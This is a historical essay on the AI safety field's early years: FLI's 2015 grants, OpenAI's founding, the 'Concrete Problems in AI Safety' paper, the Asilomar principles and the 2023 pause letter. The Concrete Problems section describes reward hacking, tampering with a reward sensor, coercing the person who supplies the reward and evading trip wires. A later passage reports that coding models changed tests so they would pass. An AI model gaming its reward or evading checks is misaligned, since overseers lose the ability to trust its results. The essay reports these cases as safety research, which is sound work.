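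Open Philanthropy also had reservations about the process. FLI had told finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the low budgets contributed, and that this was partly why deep learning was under-represented. In hindsight the gap matters because companies went on to build their most powerful systems with deep learning.

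A year and a half later, the grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers. By the time it reviewed the programme, Open Philanthropy had become more concerned that researchers could describe a project as safety work and then do what they would have done anyway. Many projects were also small, at around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost. The letter had at least one result outside FLI's circle. An official at the National Science Foundation, a large US government funder, contacted Russell partly because of the letter, and Russell pressed for similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals.

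### OpenAI, eleven months later

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Musk. He had considered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and concluded "almost definitely not". In the email, which is in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, it seemed good "for someone other than Google to do it first". In a longer extract in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, he proposed "a Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, the staff would earn start-up-style pay if it worked, and the project would support all regulation.

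Google owned DeepMind, whose founders had helped to organise the meeting in San Juan. Musk attended the meeting and signed the letter. Altman is not in the group photograph. Less than five months later, the two men were discussing how to develop the technology before DeepMind, another signatory's company.

They launched OpenAI that December, with Greg Brockman and Sutskever among the founders. Sutskever, who had also attended the conference, became its chief scientist. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) summarises the founding promise as putting safety and the public good first. According to OpenAI (2024), the founders had realised by early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and Musk then demanded majority ownership and complete control, which the others refused. OpenAI published this account during a lawsuit with Musk, who had left in 2018, so it is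 one side's story. Musk lost the case in 2026.

### Yudkowsky's charge

In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that the launch of OpenAI had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He thought Musk's new company had destroyed a "nascent spirit of cooperation", and added that nothing else the founders had done mattered by comparison. He was arguing about the social status of billionaires at the time, which may partly explain the harsh tone, but people who knew him took the remarks as his real view.

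Others who shared his worry gave reasons for it. Once OpenAI existed, the world had two leading laboratories trying to build general AI, and two are harder to coordinate than one. OpenAI also published its methods, which showed many other groups that large language models worked and made investors more willing to fund them, so there would be more competitors and less time. They also thought the ideal of openness was itself harmful. They argued that giving everyone powerful AI is dangerous if nobody knows how to control it, and that if somebody does know, that person has already solved the hard part.

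Many people in the field disagreed. Some thought cooperation had never been likely. Countries struggle to cooperate on nuclear weapons, carbon emissions and vaccines, and AI looked harder still because it offered a large strategic advantage, moved quickly and needed little capital. The claim about capital has held up poorly, given that OpenAI's founders learned in 2017 how much they would need. If only a few organisations can afford to compete, an agreement among them is easier to imagine.

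Others replied that a race was coming anyway. DeepMind had made a dramatic advance in 2016 with AlphaGo, a program that beat a champion at the board game Go, and it was unclear why OpenAI's later announcements should count as a worse escalation. One of OpenAI's critics conceded that a race might have been inevitable, and said that DeepMind would deserve about as much blame if it had come second. Some people also thought things could have turned out worse. They had expected general AI to come from finance or from big technology companies with no interest in the danger, and they were relieved that the leading laboratories had founders who at least talked about it.

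OpenAI's defenders also pointed to its staff. It had employed leading safety researchers, including Christiano, who worked on alignment there for several years. This defence was weaker by 2021, because many of them had left, some to found the rival company Anthropic. Critics added that these researchers could have done the same work at DeepMind. That is plausible for some of them, though nobody can say whether DeepMind would have hired them all or given them as much freedom.

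The evidence from 2015 offers Yudkowsky limited support. Soares reported a "shared desire to work together", and that summer MIRI was still building relationships with DeepMind and Vicarious, another AI company whose founders had been in San Juan. But neither the letter nor the priorities document includes a call for companies to coordinate, share what they learn about safety or avoid a race, and no conference session was about competition between laboratories. If participants made informal promises, the confidentiality rule has kept them private. They may well have felt a spirit of cooperation, but Altman had never been part of it, and they wrote down nothing that could have held Musk to it.

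Nobody can know whether the race would have come just as fast without OpenAI, and some of the people best placed to judge were reluctant to speak. One researcher who had left OpenAI for DeepMind wrote in 2021 that people with inside experience and a poor opinion of the company felt constrained in what they could say publicly. A narrower charge is easier to support, because Altman's email shows that he treated AI as unstoppable and went straight to who should build it first, without suggesting that anyone try to reach an agreement with Google.

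## How did "Concrete Problems" bring the subject into machine learning?

FLI's 2015 letter and research priorities invited AI researchers to work on safety, but many of the most prominent ones still thought worrying about superintelligence was a waste of time. In June 2016, six machine-learning researchers published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which gave their colleagues a way to work on safety without changing their minds about superintelligence.

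### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, supplied the sceptics' favourite comparison. In a 2015 interview, which survives in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Either might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He used the line again at a San Francisco conference in March 2016. According to Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, he added that he didn't object to people starting committees on the subject but didn't want to be on one.

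Ng was claiming both that the danger is remote and that nobody yet knows how to work on it. Stuart Russell later answered the first claim by asking, in a passage that *Book Review* quotes, whether we would wait until 2068 to start on a solution if astronomers saw an asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. That is a good reply to the first claim, but with an asteroid we would at least know what to measure. To answer the second claim, someone had to produce a list of things to do.

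Much of the public argument was instead about who was on which side. In May 2015 the writer Ramez Naam collected statements from experts who were not worried in *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, and pointed out that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers. Scott Alexander replied within weeks with a counter-list, *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. He included only senior professors and respected industry scientists who had made several strong statements, and found ten living ones, plus Turing and Good. One was Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial, error and reward. Sutton had warned the San Juan conference that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries".

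However, Alexander's list was open to researchers who predicted either extreme risk or a near-term singularity, so it includes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who looked forward to machines taking over. The list is better evidence that eminent people expected superintelligence than that they feared it.

Alexander didn't put much weight on the lists, because he thought the two camps hardly disagreed about what to do. The sceptics said that a couple of bright people should start on the preliminaries, but that nobody should panic or try to ban AI research. The believers made the same two points in the opposite order. His best example was Yann LeCun, head of Facebook's AI lab and probably the most vocal sceptic, who thought that even a very unlikely and distant AI uprising was something "we still need to think about". Russell quoted Alexander's passage in *Human Compatible*.

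This was probably a fair description of 2015, when the believers were asking for very little. But people can agree that a couple of bright researchers should work on a problem and still disagree about whether it needs a thousand. Alexander conceded that people still differed seriously over how quickly to act, because they disagreed about whether AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to deal with the problem when it came. He saw less evidence than he would have liked that most AI researchers understood that possibility.

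The sceptics were still confident in September 2016, when the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, the Stanford project that grew out of the AAAI panel, issued its first report. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) describes the report as an examination of eight areas of city life that AI was already starting to affect. The report also said that no race of superhuman robots was "on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell complained that it offered no evidence for this, and compared the claim to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure.

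That same month Oren Etzioni published a poll that sits awkwardly with the Stanford panel's sentence, although he meant it as a blow against Bostrom. In March AAAI had sent an anonymous question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, who are people with long and significant records in the field. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the 80 replies:

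| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Within a decade | 0% |
| Between 10 and 25 years from now | 7.5% |
| Over 25 years from now | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Three-quarters of the Fellows who answered expected superintelligence at some point. Etzioni argued that anything more than 25 years away was "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

Etzioni hadn't asked the researchers he polled whether they were worried. Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Russell made this decisive objection in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Russell had taken part in the poll himself and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted him among the unworried. Bostrom had never claimed that superintelligence was close, and by Etzioni's reasoning people could also ignore climate change. Dafoe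 and Russell preferred Bostrom's own survey of the most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically. Alexander had noticed a weakness in that survey too, since people who took human-level AI seriously may have been more likely to reply. Researchers later ran much larger surveys, but in 2016 nobody had good evidence of what the field as a whole believed.

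### Written for colleagues

Dario Amodei came to the subject partly through faults in systems he and his colleagues were building. He had worked on speech recognition at Baidu, Ng's company, before moving to Google. A recogniser trained on clear, unaccented American speech did terribly with accents or background noise, and Google's photo software had labelled people of colour as gorillas. In an FLI interview two months after "Concrete Problems" (Conn 2016, *Transcript*), Amodei said he had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking. He wanted something between their visions of the far future and a technical literature scattered across unrelated specialities.

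Dario Amodei and Chris Olah also had to win over their colleagues. In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among founders of the company the two men later helped to start, one speaker, apparently Olah, calls the paper "almost a kind of political project". Many researchers didn't take safety seriously, so the plan was to collect problems that people would find reasonable and recruit credible authors from several institutions. The speaker talked to 20 researchers at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, to build support for publication. Amodei, Olah and Dan Mané, all at Google Brain, wrote the paper with Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford, Paul Christiano at Berkeley and John Schulman at OpenAI.

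The six already had ties to the AI safety organisations. FLI's grant programme supported Christiano, and Shane Legg and Peter Norvig, who had helped to organise the San Juan conference, commented on the draft. In an Open Philanthropy post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Karnofsky (2016) disclosed that four of the six were friends and technical advisers of the organisation. People who already cared about the problem wrote the paper for colleagues who mostly didn't, so mainstream machine learning did not discover the problem by itself.

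### The cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. In an accident, somebody builds a system for a task and gets harmful results that they didn't expect. The definition excludes deliberate misuse, privacy, fairness and unemployment, though the authors support work on all of these.

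"Concrete Problems" sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. The designers may have chosen the wrong objective, or they may know the right one but find it impractical to check often. The objective may also be fine, but the system does harm because of how it learns. These three categories contain five problems, which the paper illustrates with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

Negative side effects occur when an objective leaves out things that matter. If a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way, it will probably knock the vase over. The designers can add a penalty for broken vases, but they can't list everything else that might break. A general penalty for changing the environment is hard to write. If they penalise the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the room's current state, sᵢ, and its initial state, s₀, the robot also has a reason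 to stop anyone else from changing the room. They could instead compare the robot's effects with what would have happened if it had done nothing, but a robot that is already carrying a heavy box may drop it if it suddenly does nothing.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had illustrated reward hacking with a vacuum cleaner. Similarly, if designers reward a cleaning robot for seeing no messes, it can close its eyes. Amodei and colleagues argue that such cases have general causes beyond careless design. One is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The amount of bleach a robot uses might normally indicate how much it has cleaned, but if its reward depends on bleach use, it can pour the bleach down the drain.

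A capable enough system might also tamper with the sensor or chip that computes its reward. If a person supplies the reward, the system has an incentive to "coerce or harm them". "Concrete Problems" suggests trip wires, weaknesses that engineers plant so they can stop a system that exploits one. It adds that a sufficiently capable system might recognize a trip wire and avoid it while doing less obvious harm.

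Scalable oversight is the problem of training a system when careful checks of its work take too long to do often. The cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, and asking every possible owner about every object would be impractical. Ideally its reward would reflect how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but that is far too slow for training. The robot therefore has to learn from a few careful judgements and many quick signals, such as whether any dirt is visible. As a simple first experiment, Amodei and colleagues propose training a system to balance a pole while showing it the reward on only a random tenth of its attempts, to see whether it learns nearly as fast as it would with every reward shown.

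Safe exploration matters because a learning robot has to try things. A cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Engineers can write a rule that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too near the ground. Writing such rules works if engineers can foresee every disaster, which they probably can't for a system that runs a power grid. They could let that system practise in simulation, or explore only where a person or a trusted program could rescue it.

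The last problem is robustness to distributional shift, which occurs when conditions in use differ from those in training. A robot that learned its job on factory floors may use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash the office pets with soap. Amodei and colleagues want a system trained on one distribution, p₀, to often perform well on a new one, p\*, and to detect when it is performing badly. One standard method assumes that only the mix of inputs changes and that the relation between an input x and its correct answer y stays the same, so that p₀(y|x) = p\*(y|x). Engineers can then weight each training example by p\*(x)/p₀(x), so that inputs that are more common in the new setting than in training count for more. The resulting estimates are very unreliable unless the two distributions are close. Engineers also can't test the assumption, so the system may fail without anyone noticing.

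### Permission without belief

Amodei and colleagues cite Bostrom's book early on, mainly to set his scenarios aside. They write that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that invoking them can lead to needlessly speculative arguments. "Concrete Problems" mentions MIRI and FHI near the end, under the heading "Futurist Community", even though several of its ideas about side effects, shutdown and tampering with rewards draw on their work. In the conclusion, the authors call small accidents "a very concrete threat" and the risk of larger ones "more difficult to gauge", but they still think it prudent to develop an approach that will stay relevant as AI becomes more powerful.

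An engineer could therefore work on any of the five problems without accepting any of Bostrom's argument. For example, "Concrete Problems" challenges speech researchers to train a recogniser on a standard dataset so that it detects when noise or an accent has made it unreliable. The result would be useful even if nobody built a superintelligence, and reviewers could judge it like any other machine-learning paper. Ng had said that he didn't know how to work productively on the problem, and the paper gave him a reasonable answer.

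"Concrete Problems" suited the mood of that summer. Ariel Conn of FLI watched all four White House symposia on AI and noticed that speakers insisted on discussing only short-term issues, yet kept raising questions of control and transparency when they turned to their own research. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, Olah (2016) described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative", and MIT Technology Review reported that Google was trying to carve out "a middle way". Amodei was pleasantly surprised that journalists wrote about serious engineers rather than Terminators.

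Even Etzioni approved, telling a reporter, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Three months after the paper came out, he published his poll against Bostrom. He had arranged the poll before he could have read the paper, but his approval evidently didn't make him reconsider. He was happy for people to do the research but still rejected the fear that had led some of its authors and funders to want it.

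Amodei seemed content with that. In the interview that Conn published, he told Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute that he had never met anyone who thought nobody should work on these problems, and that he didn't mind if a large part of the field left them to others. David Krueger, who had also commented on the draft, found the same attitude much more troubling. The polite strangers he met at conferences reminded him of people changing the subject with a cult member. Both men were describing much the same response, but Krueger wanted the rest of the field to be alarmed, while Amodei wanted enough researchers to make progress.

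### What grew from it

Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called the paper "a milestone" on the day Google announced it. She was a co-founder of FLI and had commented on the draft, and it was too early to know what effect the paper would have, but later evidence mostly supports her.

That year researchers held what Krueger remembers as the first AI safety workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. By 2021, according to *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021), safety workshops and panels were held regularly at NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI, three of the field's largest conferences. This was progress, but safety researchers still had no independent conference, while researchers working on fairness in machine learning had gone further in less time, establishing their own in 2017.

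The five problems also became a standard way to introduce the subject. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide, calls the paper a "landmark" and goes through its list. The guide also describes AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulated worlds for testing, among other things, whether a system reaches its goal without doing something irreversible. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses the paper's cleaning robot example.

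Safety also became a job. Amodei moved to OpenAI in the summer of 2016 and started a safety team there. Newcomers and established researchers at OpenAI told him they wanted to work on these topics. The team also studied how language models improve as they get bigger, partly because its members thought forecasting AI would help others take safety seriously. The same team helped make the models bigger, so the growth of safety jobs is poor evidence that anyone was slowing down.

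### How much of Bostrom survived?

Amodei thought "Concrete Problems" and *Superintelligence* were about the same problems. If a system more powerful than people had the faults on his list, he told Baum, "that's how you get to some of the scenarios that Bostrom is describing". He called his disagreement with the AI safety community "more tactical", because he wanted problems he could test on real systems, fix and test again. Some of the paper's examples would fit easily into Bostrom's book, such as a robot that threatens the person who controls its reward, or one that notices a trip wire and avoids it.

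But "Concrete Problems" left out Bostrom's reasons for thinking that people might have only one chance to get it right, and those reasons were mainly what made his argument urgent. It kept most of his account of what could go wrong, but it doesn't discuss a fast takeoff or a decisive strategic advantage, and its remark about trip wires is as close as it comes to a treacherous turn. Testing and fixing works well as long as faults show up in tests and people get another try. Bostrom feared that neither would be true of a superintelligence. A reader could understand all five problems and reasonably conclude that engineers would deal with them as they arose, as they do with other faults.

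There was a decent case for dropping them. Bostrom's early critics doubted the speed of takeoff most, and none of the five problems depends on it. Olah also probably couldn't have won over his colleagues at Google Brain with a paper about machines seizing control of the future. But the researchers who welcomed "Concrete Problems" had agreed to much less than Bostrom's thesis, so their approval is little evidence of whether they found him any more convincing.

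The founder who called the paper a political project now thinks its research agenda hasn't "held up that well" and didn't pick "really the right problems", though he considers the paper an important moment in building consensus. This is a little harsh. Safe exploration has perhaps become less pressing, since language models do much of their trial and error inside walled-off software, where mistakes do little harm. But scalable oversight has become more pressing, because people can't check every step when an AI agent works for hours. Reward hacking has become a routine engineering problem. By 2025 companies were training models to write software by rewarding them when their code passed automated tests, and some models learned to change the tests or to write code that worked only for the cases being tested.

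## What did the Asilomar principles commit anyone to?

In January 2017, seven months after "Concrete Problems" came out, FLI held a second conference at Asilomar, the Californian centre where the AAAI panel had met in 2009. Several of the best-known sceptics attended. The participants endorsed a text that mentions superintelligence and existential risk, whereas FLI's 2015 letter had named no particular danger.

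Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, lists just under 160 participants, about twice as many as in Puerto Rico. They included Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI. One of five half-day sessions covered superintelligence, on Saturday afternoon, between a session on human-level AI and one on law. FLI again limited what people could report, but this time it posted videos of most of the talks and panels.

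### Drafting by survey

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted to discover "the AI community's shared vision for AI, should it exist". According to its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers began by reading existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI. They made a long list of opinions and merged overlapping ones into draft principles. Before the conference, they surveyed the participants and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the drafts and proposed new principles, better wording and sometimes several rival versions of the same principle. FLI then asked everyone about each version and kept only the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent supported.

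If everyone answered, about 16 people could block a principle, which gave sceptics an effective veto. Language about existential risk still passed, but the rule also favoured wording that people could accept for different reasons.

Much of the content wasn't new. The philosopher Patrick Lin, a participant, said he signed because FLI had produced "something like a meta-analysis" of earlier proposals, including those from Stanford, the White House and the engineers' association IEEE (Conn 2017, *Patrick Lin Interview*).

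### What the 23 principles ask for

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has three groups:

- Research Issues (1–5) covers the goals and funding of research, relations with policymakers, and cooperation between developers.
- Ethics and Values (6–18) covers safety, explanations for failures, privacy, shared benefits, human control and autonomous weapons.
- Longer-term Issues (19–23) covers the possible limits of AI, catastrophic risks, self-improving systems and superintelligence.

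Principle 5, on race avoidance, is that developers "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Companies can follow it and still race, provided they don't skimp on safety. It also doesn't specify which standards they should meet or who should check that they do, and in 2017 hardly any standards existed for advanced AI.

Under principle 19, on capability caution, people should avoid "strong assumptions regarding upper limits" on what AI will be able to do, because there is "no consensus" about them. At least nine in ten participants agreed to this principle. Under principle 23, developers should build superintelligence only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" and for everyone's benefit, a condition that any company building it would probably claim to meet.

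Only three principles use "must", while the others mostly use "should". One protects people's liberty when AI processes their personal data. The other two are in the longer-term group. One of these covers AI systems that improve or copy themselves, which "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". The other requires people to plan for and reduce catastrophic or existential risks to a degree "commensurate with their expected impact". The participants probably found strict rules for such systems easier to accept because nobody knew how to build them yet.

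The word "commensurate" also allows people who disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe to accept principle 21 and draw opposite conclusions from it. Expected impact is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so someone who thinks a catastrophe almost impossible can conclude that it deserves almost no effort. Lin had the opposite worry, that the size of a harm that would affect everyone on Earth could dominate the calculation even at a probability of 0.000001 per cent and mislead people about how much to do.

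### A coming-out party

Scott Alexander attended the conference and wrote the most candid account of it, *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). He called the conference partly "a coming-out party for AI safety research". One of the most popular talks was about breaking the taboo on the subject. The speaker described a postdoc who hid his study of AI safety from his professor and later learned that the professor was secretly studying it too.

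Alexander thought the organisers had made a "wildly successful" contribution to the "normalization" of the subject. They invited people to talk about weapons, biased algorithms and jobs, and scheduled an afternoon on superintelligence in the middle. A researcher could tell friends he had come for the economics and just happened to hear Musk talk about superintelligence. Once there, he saw prestigious people applaud calls to break the taboo and heard colleagues discuss their lucrative grants. Alexander concluded that this created common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. Everyone now "knew" that they all valued alignment research, and the conference established this "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

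He was less impressed by the principles, and called most of them "generic platitudes". He found it hilarious to watch geniuses debate them over lunch. Some participants rolled their eyes, while others became so invested that, according to his girlfriend, they did everything short of coming to blows.

FLI's interviews with signatories partly bear him out. Two of the signatories had nearly opposite attitudes to superintelligence. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the principle on capability caution but said it "bothers me". He thought it implied that superhuman AI might arrive very soon, and he worried much more about job losses and terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville read the same principle as a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as possible and to prepare for that.

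There was more real agreement about alignment research. Anca Dragan of Berkeley and Francesca Rossi of IBM both singled out the principle on value alignment, although Dragan was thinking of machines that optimise the wrong goal and Rossi was thinking of people and machines working as a team. FLI chose whom to interview and quote, so the interviews don't show how common such views were. But Alexander's suspicion fits the principles about superintelligence better than it fits alignment, which researchers could value for ordinary reasons.

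The conference helped make AI safety respectable mainly by making researchers feel they had permission to study it. The postdoc and his professor already believed the subject was worth studying, but each needed to learn that the other agreed.

### Signatures and resolutions

The signature count grew quickly and then stopped. An early Gizmodo report put it at nearly 2,300, including 880 AI and robotics researchers. By August 2018, the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reported more than 3,800 signatories, among them Hassabis, Musk, Bengio, Stephen Hawking and Google's Jeff Dean. In June 2023 there were 5,720, made up of 1,797 researchers and 3,923 others. FLI's page still showed 5,720 in April 2026, so either nobody had signed in nearly three years or FLI had stopped counting. By then FLI had collected over 106,000 signatures for a 2025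 statement that demands much more than principle 23, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

California gave the principles their best-known official endorsement. FLI announced in 2018 that the state had "adopted legislation", but this was true only in a weak sense. The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) is a resolution that reprints the principles and "expresses its support" for them as guiding values. FLI acknowledged that the principles created no enforceable rules. The resolution required nothing of anyone, so legislators had little reason to oppose it, and nobody in either house voted against it.

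In 2023 a member of the California Assembly introduced an almost identical resolution, *ACR 96*. The Assembly passed it by 74 votes to 0, but it never got past the Senate Judiciary Committee. No organisation, not even FLI, had registered support or opposition.

The legislature's own staff seem to have misremembered the principles. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *ACR 96 (Hoover)* (2023), an analysis for members, says that the resolution does not speak specifically to the existential threat in that May's extinction statement. It does not mention that principle 21, which it reprints in full, is about "catastrophic or existential risks". Another analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), overstates the principles. It quotes as a "key admonition" that people should "recognize that [AI's] risks are potentially catastrophic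 or existential", but none of the 23 principles contains that sentence, and principle 21 is more guarded. The same analysis accurately calls the principles "aspirational rather than prescriptive".

That analysis was for a bill with legal force, under which companies could not escape liability by arguing that an AI had caused harm autonomously. The principles appear in the analysis as background, where they were modestly useful as a respectable source legislators could cite for the idea that AI might be very dangerous.

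### Did later guidelines follow Asilomar?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), in a profile of its *Asilomar AI Principles*, describes them as "formative to many subsequent AI ethics and governance efforts". Blue and Hogan (2024), two Canadian critics of the principles, partly agree. In *Getting democracy wrong*, they say the principles were among the first of their kind and helped set the agenda for later frameworks.

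In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, most of them published after 2016. The most common themes were transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but no principle appeared in all 84. In 2020 a Harvard team led by Jessica Fjeld reviewed 36 documents and identified eight themes, broadly similar to those in the 2019 study. Neither team found superintelligence or existential risk to be a common theme.

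The Asilomar principles touch on most of the common themes, but they don't explicitly address bias or discrimination, which became central to later guidelines. The five longer-term principles that made Asilomar distinctive mostly didn't spread. Its overlap with later guidelines is poor evidence of influence, because FLI had compiled its list from earlier reports that later authors could also read.

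At least one later set of principles drew directly on the Asilomar list. In 2018 AI4People, a European group led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, derived five general principles from six existing documents, including the Asilomar principles. FLI can fairly say that later authors took its list seriously, but "formative" is too strong a word for the part of the list that set it apart.

### Racing

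Alexander's notes describe the problem principle 5 was supposed to address. If two teams are equally close to superintelligence, and the first to finish gains an enormous advantage, both will probably skip safety testing. Participants thought countries would need to cooperate, then realised they knew few Chinese and Russian AI researchers. Alexander asked his blog's readers for introductions.

Lin doubted that a principle would help much even among Americans. He told Conn that people need a shared culture before they will cooperate, and that "there is no AI community". Doctors and lawyers have training requirements, licences and codes of ethics, but anyone who can write code can work on AI, whether at Google or at home. He said norms were much better than nothing, but if they were the main line of defence, "we're going to be in for a rough ride".

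OpenAI's first important step was a promise in the spirit of principle 5. In its April 2018 charter, the company committed to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building general AI before OpenAI did. This promise was more specific than anything in the Asilomar text.

Later behaviour was different:

- In February 2023 Google announced a chatbot, Bard, just over two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Bloomberg reported that April that an employee who tested Bard had called it "a pathological liar", and that a manager had overruled colleagues who judged it unready. Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment.
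- In March 2023 Musk signed FLI's pause letter. That same month he incorporated xAI, a new company that would compete with both OpenAI and Google.
- In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to make it only if the overall risk of severe harm did not rise meaningfully.

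OpenAI's change bears most directly on principle 5. Developers were supposed to cooperate so that competition wouldn't lower their standards, and OpenAI had written down the conditions under which competition might lower them. Musk's new company is harder to call a breach, since principle 5 doesn't prevent anyone from entering the race. The companies also followed the principle in part. In July 2023 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. But they were still competing hard to release better models, and no outsider could hold them to a standard that the principles had never specified.

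FLI itself complained in the pause letter that developers weren't living up to the principles. It cited principle 20, that people should plan for advanced AI "with commensurate care and resources", and described a "dangerous race" between developers. Blue and Hogan point to a survey of 47 ethics guidelines by Blair Attard-Frost and colleagues, who concluded that ordinary business norms of competition and secrecy undermine such principles in practice. The race to release chatbots fits that conclusion well.

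### The other Asilomar

Biologists had already made the name Asilomar famous. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms, and the biochemist Paul Berg proposed putting genes from a monkey virus into a virus that infects bacteria found in the human gut. Colleagues worried about what might escape from the laboratory. In July 1974 Berg and others published a letter asking scientists to hold off on two kinds of these experiments. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes them as giving bacteria new resistance genes and linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria carry.

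About 140 scientists then met at Asilomar for four days in February 1975 to decide how the work could safely resume. They recommended physical and biological barriers to contain newly created organisms. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded.

The biologists had stopped some experiments before they met in 1975, and afterwards a major funder attached conditions to its money. Nobody stopped an experiment before or after the 2017 AI conference, and no funder or regulator required anyone to follow the principles. Reporters also had better access in 1975. According to Berg, as reported by Quartz, about 15 per cent of the participants came from the media.

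News reports linked FLI's conference to the earlier biotechnology meeting from the start. GeekWire reported that the AI principles came from the same place as the famous limits on biotechnology. The comparison made FLI's conference look good, but historians are less sure that the earlier meeting deserves its reputation.

Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, calls the meeting "near-mythic". He thinks its legacy is the model of self-regulation that people took from it, more than its specific rules. In that model, scientists govern themselves and so secure both public trust and the future benefits of their work. In earlier work, which Blue and Hogan summarise, he argued that this model gets democracy wrong. He thinks the public should help decide what a technology is for, and that experts who stand to gain from it should not settle the question among themselves and then ask for trust.

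Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, asks how representative the meeting was. Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was absent and could have improved the discussion of them. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, finds that the rules local governments around Boston made after the meeting helped the biotechnology industry to grow there, which is evidence against the assumption that binding rules must hold a technology back.

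Blue and Hogan apply Hurlbut's criticism to FLI, but some of their claims are inaccurate. They say that more than 1,000 people attended the AI conference, which is several times the actual number, and that it focused on existential risk, though only one session in five covered that topic. They list Meredith Whittaker among the AI ethics researchers who stayed away, but the caption to the group photograph names her, and Kate Crawford, another critic of the industry, spoke on a panel with Altman. They are right, though, that FLI's participants came by invitation and that people harmed by existing AI systems had little part in the drafting.

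Their best point is that commercial interests make self-government harder. Veterans of the 1975 meeting and others gathered in 2000 to consider its lessons, and concluded that its model no longer suited biotechnology, partly because commercial interests had become so strong. Berg warned in 2008 that once company scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late" for this kind of self-government. In 1975 most researchers in his field worked for public institutions. At the 2017 conference, the people best placed to follow principle 5 worked for Google, DeepMind, Facebook and OpenAI, which were already competing.

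## What did the 2023 extinction statement prove?

At Asilomar, FLI had not asked anyone to give up anything specific. In March 2023 it asked the leading AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for six months, but they did not stop. Two months later, the heads of three of those companies signed a one-sentence statement about human extinction that did not commit them to any action.

### The pause letter

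The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable model, eight days earlier. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and they asked governments to impose one if the companies didn't act quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The signatories also wanted dedicated regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, liability for harm caused by AI and public money for safety research.

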